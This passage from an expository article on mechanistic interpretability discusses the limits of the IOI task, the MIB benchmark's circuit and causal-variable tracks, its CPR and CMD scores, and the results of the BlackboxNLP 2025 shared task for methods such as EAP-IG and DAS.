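The SAE results show that failures also need careful interpretation. In May 2024, SAEs did worse than hand-made features on IOI, which counted against the idea that any reasonably trained SAE would match them. That left open whether any SAE could, and the June results showed that some could. Neither result could establish that SAEs work well in general. A failure counts against a method only if the researchers used it properly, and they can rarely tell from one task whether the method or its settings were at fault.

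### Distance from anything people need

Even a method that works on many toy tasks may have little practical use. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that simple problems hide the hardest part of interpretability, because people can guess the mechanism before they start. He wanted researchers to judge tools by whether they help with practical engineering problems. Claude's good guess about entity tracking supports his argument. If an AI system can outline the explanation from one prompt, finding it in the network is weak evidence that a method could discover something unexpected.

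In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely, it would work on problems closer to AI safety and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for those problems. Another reason to move away from IOI-style analysis is the effort it can require. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right attributes for their SAE test can take substantial work on each new task, and that more complex tasks require more work.

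Narrow tasks are still useful, much as model organisms such as fruit flies are useful in biology. Biologists study flies partly because earlier work makes new experiments easier to carry out and check, not because flies are typical animals. In the dispute over DAS, for example, Makelov and colleagues knew from the published circuit where to look for the position signal, and Wu and colleagues could repeat the experiment on the same model and prompts within two months. Both sides could then argue about the interpretation without disputing the measurements.

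More useful tasks would be closer to practice, but the other risks would remain. Once many groups share a proxy task, they can tune their methods to it, and its published answers can enter the training data of later AI agents.

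## What does a benchmark with several tasks add?

Researchers who test a method on several tasks, under rules fixed in advance, have fewer chances to tune it to one familiar answer. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, for this purpose. Its two tracks compare methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information.

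### The tasks, and the models that can do them

MIB has four main tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and multiple choice and ARC because researchers had not. The arithmetic task is to add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits. Each multiple-choice prompt contains a fact, a question about that fact ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") and four lettered options, so a model has to handle the format but needs no outside knowledge. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, uses the same format for school science questions, divided into an easy set and a challenge set.

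MIB pairs every prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt, which it calls a counterfactual. This removes one of the choices that made earlier IOI scores hard to compare. Anyone can download the training, validation and public test prompts, but researchers have to upload their circuits to get a score on the private test set. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test prompts, so a method fitted to particular names should do worse on them. The private prompts don't protect against tuning a method to IOI itself, because they test the same behaviour.

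MIB's rule is to use a model for a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the prompts right. The table shows the combinations of model and task for which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports circuit scores.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | yes |
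| Multiple choice | – | yes | yes | yes |
| ARC, easy | – | – | yes | yes |
| ARC, challenge | – | – | – | yes |

GPT-2 small, the model used for most of the published circuits, appears only under IOI. Checking a GPT-2 result on another of these tasks therefore requires changing the model too, which makes it hard to tell whether the task or the model caused a difference. Llama 3.1 is the only model in every row, although its 69% top-prediction accuracy on IOI should have excluded it under the 75% rule.

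### One score for circuits of every size

A faithfulness score describes a single circuit, whereas MIB is meant to grade the method that produced it. Researchers therefore submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a ranking from which the evaluation code can cut those circuits. Plotting faithfulness f against circuit size k gives a curve, and Mueller and colleagues derive two scores from it:

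CPR = area under the curve f(k)

CMD = area between the curve and 1

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, for which 0 is ideal.

To put circuits made of nodes, edges and single neurons on the same scale, MIB measures size by a weighted count of edges:

size = Σ (neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u), summed over the circuit's edges u → v

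A "neuron" here is one dimension of a node's output. Each node's output in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If a circuit keeps 192 of them from one head, each edge leaving that head counts as a quarter of an edge. Including the whole head counts as including all of its outgoing edges. The benchmark then adds up these counts and divides the total by the number of possible edges.

An invented method with only three points on its curve shows how the two scores work:

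| Circuit size | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.5 × (0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85

CMD = 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35

The CMD is rough because it uses so few points. Joining the faithfulness values with straight lines gives a curve that crosses 1 before size 0.5, and the exact area is then 0.27. MIB also approximates the areas with sums, but it uses more points.

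The circuit of size 0.5 favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises the CPR but also the CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that make a model good at a task, while CMD is suited to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

For a single curve, CMD can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1. Yet one version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so the two scores must come from different series of circuits. Presumably one series includes only the parts that help the right answer, while the other also includes parts that work against it, such as the negative name movers. A method that does well on both scores has therefore not done so with a single circuit.

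### Which methods found the best circuits?

Gradient-based attribution and mask learning did best overall. Mueller and colleagues report that attribution with integrated gradients beat plain attribution and most other methods, and that UGS, a mask-learning method, also performed well. They also found that circuits built from edges beat circuits built from nodes. The table gives CMD scores from Arad and colleagues for GPT-2 small on IOI and for Llama 3.1 on every task. Of the two versions of EAP-IG, one blends the clean and corrupted prompts at the model's input and the other blends them at its internal activations.

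| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Llama, IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, averages | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

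The random scores give a sense of scale. A curve that stayed at 0 until the circuit included half the model, and then rose in a straight line to 1, would have a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25.

Mueller and colleagues also conclude that patching with counterfactual values works better than the alternatives. The second and third rows support this, but every score in the table comes from a test that replaces the parts outside the circuit with counterfactual values. This gives a method that estimates the effect of that same replacement an advantage over one that estimates the effect of replacing parts with averages. A test that used averages might have favoured the averaging method.

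The benchmark also includes an InterpBench network with a known circuit, where methods are scored by their AUC for recovering the known edges. The order is different here. EAP-IG with activations leads at 0.81, then EAP with averages at 0.78, EAP with counterfactual values at 0.73 and EAP-IG with inputs at 0.71, while a random ranking gets 0.44. EAP with averages is second here but last or nearly last on most of the language tasks. One artificial network isn't enough to settle which order is right, but methods that recover built-in edges well evidently don't always do well at reproducing a model's behaviour.

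### Does the ranking on IOI carry over?

If IOI gave the same ranking of methods as the other tasks, testing on IOI alone would do little harm. Four methods, the last four rows of the table above, have a CMD score for all 11 combinations of model and task. Averaged over the four models, their IOI scores put EAP-IG with activations first (0.02), then EAP-IG with inputs (0.025), EAP with counterfactual values (0.06) and EAP with averages (0.19). That order makes six predictions about which of two methods is better. Each can be compared with the results for the seven combinations that don't involve IOI:

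| Other task | Same order as IOI | Tied | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| ARC | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Results on IOI predict results on arithmetic well, on multiple choice fairly well and on ARC not at all. All eight reversals on ARC occur in Llama. Someone who picked EAP-IG with activations for its IOI scores would get a CMD of 0.37 on ARC's challenge questions, twice that of plain EAP. Only one of the six predictions, that counterfactual values beat averages, held every time, and the design of the test favours that result. Some of the other reversals depend on a difference of 0.01, and Arad and colleagues give no error bars, so the count of reversals is only a rough measure of agreement.

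IOI barely separates good methods on GPT-2 small any more. The three baselines with counterfactual values all have a CMD of 0.03, and the five newer methods in the 2025 results score 0.02 or 0.03. On ARC's challenge questions, the same three baselines range from 0.18 to 0.37.

CPR gives a stronger example. Node attribution patching (NAP) scores whole nodes instead of edges. On IOI in Llama, its CPR is 0.26, about what the straight-line curve would get, compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG with inputs. On multiple choice in the same model, NAP scores 1.69 and EAP-IG scores 1.05. Adding integrated gradients raises NAP's score to 1.87, the highest for that model and task. So scoring edges does not always work better than scoring nodes, and a researcher who had tried NAP only on IOI would have had good reason to drop it.

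Even within IOI, which method does better depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, actually patching each edge gives a CPR of 2.30, better than the 1.85 from the EAP-IG approximation, as one would expect. In Qwen the order reverses, with 1.21 for actual patching and 1.63 for EAP-IG. Patching edges one at a time can miss how they act together, so measuring each edge exactly doesn't guarantee the best circuit.

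The method that did best on IOI also did well on other tasks. Among the six baselines with a CPR for every combination of model and task, EAP-IG with inputs ranked first or joint first on IOI in all four models, and first on four of the seven other combinations.

### New entries in the 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran an open competition using MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and a fourth team entered two methods for the other track. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, published the results in November 2025 and left the leaderboard open.

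*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined existing methods. The parallel version averages the scores that three variants of EAP give to each edge, which worked better than taking a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum. The sequential version uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, a slower mask-learning method. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores, and it had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.43). In Qwen, the hybrid matched the parallel version on IOI (1.88) and was only slightly ahead of EAP-IG on multiple choice (1.19 against 1.16).

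Another team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, left the scoring alone and changed how edges are selected. EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others. The team resampled the training prompts many times and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges, filled the rest by absolute size, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. Arad and colleagues suggest that discarding strong but inconsistent edges makes the circuit behave more like the full model. (Two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were also on this team.)

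This method's CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of the nine combinations the team entered, including all four for IOI. On the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, it was 0.45, five times plain EAP's. That task had only 50 private test prompts, so a few odd ones could have contributed, but the gap is large.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored entire paths from the input to the logits. Removing an edge disturbs every path through it, so they altered the signals between nodes to cancel only one path's contribution. On IOI, this method tied for the best CMD in GPT-2 small (0.02), but in Qwen its CMD was 0.57, much closer to that of a random ranking (0.72) than to those of the other methods with counterfactual values (0.15 or less).

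Both failures would have gone unnoticed if the teams had tested only on IOI in GPT-2 small. But most entries hardly used the wider choice of tasks. IOI accounts for 12 of the 21 CMD scores for the best-known versions of the new circuit methods (three ensembles, the edge selection and the path method). No team submitted results for ARC's challenge questions. Arad and colleagues point out that limited memory, running time or access to processors could explain the gaps. They didn't compare how much computation the methods used, so a small gain may have required a lot more of it.

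### Finding a variable instead of a circuit

A circuit shows which parts a network needs for a task, but not necessarily what information they hold. In MIB's second track, researchers write a small causal model of the task, essentially a program with named variables, and then try to find one of those variables in the network's activations.

Suppose a program for addition has a variable for the carried one. The base prompt is 13 + 25, which needs no carry, and the counterfactual prompt is 17 + 25, which does. Running the program on the base prompt with the carry set to its value from the counterfactual changes the answer from 38 to 48. The experimenter then makes the matching swap in the network, replacing only the features that supposedly hold the carry. The network passes if it also answers 48. An answer of 42 would mean the swap had brought over other information too. The score is the percentage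 of prompt pairs on which the network and the program agree.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such features by learning a rotation. Let h_b and h_c be the activations on the base and counterfactual prompts, R a rotation matrix, and P a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. The patched activation is

h′ = Rᵀ(P R h_c + (I − P) R h_b)

DAS rotates both activations, takes the first k coordinates from the counterfactual and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation R until the network's answers match the program's. With k = 1, this is the one-direction patch in the dispute over interpretability illusions.

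The rotation matters because a variable may be spread over several neurons. Suppose two neurons have values (3, 1) on the base prompt and (5, 5) on the counterfactual, and the model reads the variable from their sum. Swapping only the first neuron gives (5, 1), with a sum of 6 instead of 10. Swapping both gives the right sum but overwrites the difference between them, which may encode other information. A rotation that makes the sum and the difference separate coordinates lets us swap only the sum. The result is (6, 4), which has the counterfactual's sum and the base's difference.

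The other baselines learn a mask, which selects the features to swap. These features are neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE features. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers. Continent and country come from RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities. In RAVEL, a swap should change one attribute of a city and leave the others unchanged. The last two rows are the new entries from the shared task, both extensions of DAS.

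| Method | Continent | Country | Carried one | Position of right option | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 54 | 77 | 94 |
| Mask over neurons | 68 | 53 | 47 | 66 | 86 |
| Mask over principal components | 62 | 48 | 37 | 53 | 65 |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 | 50 | 38 | 58 | 80 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 35 | 46 | 77 |
| DAS with a non-linear function | 84 | 70 | 53 | – | – |
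| DAS with an added MLP | 83 | 70 | – | 81 | 95 |

Among the baselines, DAS leads in every column, and SAE features do worse than ordinary neurons. The one exception Mueller and colleagues list is the continent variable in Gemma 2, where SAEs did better than neurons. In the shared task's figures, SAEs lead there by one point (72 against 71), and only at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues also found that SAE results varied widely, sometimes coming close to the best method and sometimes to the worst.

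DAS doesn't always score highest. For the carried one in Gemma 2, it averages 31 across layers, just below all three masks. At its best layer it reaches 35, the same as swapping the whole vector, while the masks reach 43 or 44. DAS also requires the variable to be specified in advance, because it trains on the program's answers. A poor DAS score could mean that the network computes the sum without that variable, in which case finding nothing is correct. Averaging over layers has a similar problem, because it penalizes a method for layers where the variable may not exist. Taking only the best layer avoids this but can make the test too easy. For Llama's answer token, every baseline then scores 99 or 100, including the one that swaps the whole vector.

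Arad and colleagues describe the gains of the two new methods over DAS as significant across tasks and models. In Llama, the gains are large for the city attributes, at 8 to 12 points. Elsewhere, the results range from 1 point worse than DAS to 4 points better. The findings paper also warns that non-linear methods may be flexible enough to locate almost any variable, even one the network doesn't contain, and that the learned features need further checks. Such a method would still score high in this track, because it changes the answers exactly as the program predicts. The simpler of the two new methods did about as well as the one with the MLP, so at least the extra flexibility wasn't what raised the scores.

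The shared task has no variable scores for IOI or ARC because nobody entered those tasks. We therefore can't tell from these results whether IOI predicts the ranking of methods in this track.

### Ablation and selection again

Nearly all of the circuit scores still depend on an ablation, always of the same kind. Using the same ablation makes the methods comparable, but it can't show whether they would rank in the same order with a different replacement value. Even with the same ablation, faithfulness can rank a worse circuit above a better one, and averaging over nine circuit sizes doesn't remove that error.

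The usual need for small models, short answers and paired prompts also influenced the choice of the four tasks. Multiple choice and ARC share a format, so methods that handle lettered options well have an advantage on both. All four language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. No task in MIB's circuit track involves writing a paragraph, following an instruction over several steps or using a tool. Results on IOI did not predict how methods ranked even on ARC's school science questions, which have four options.
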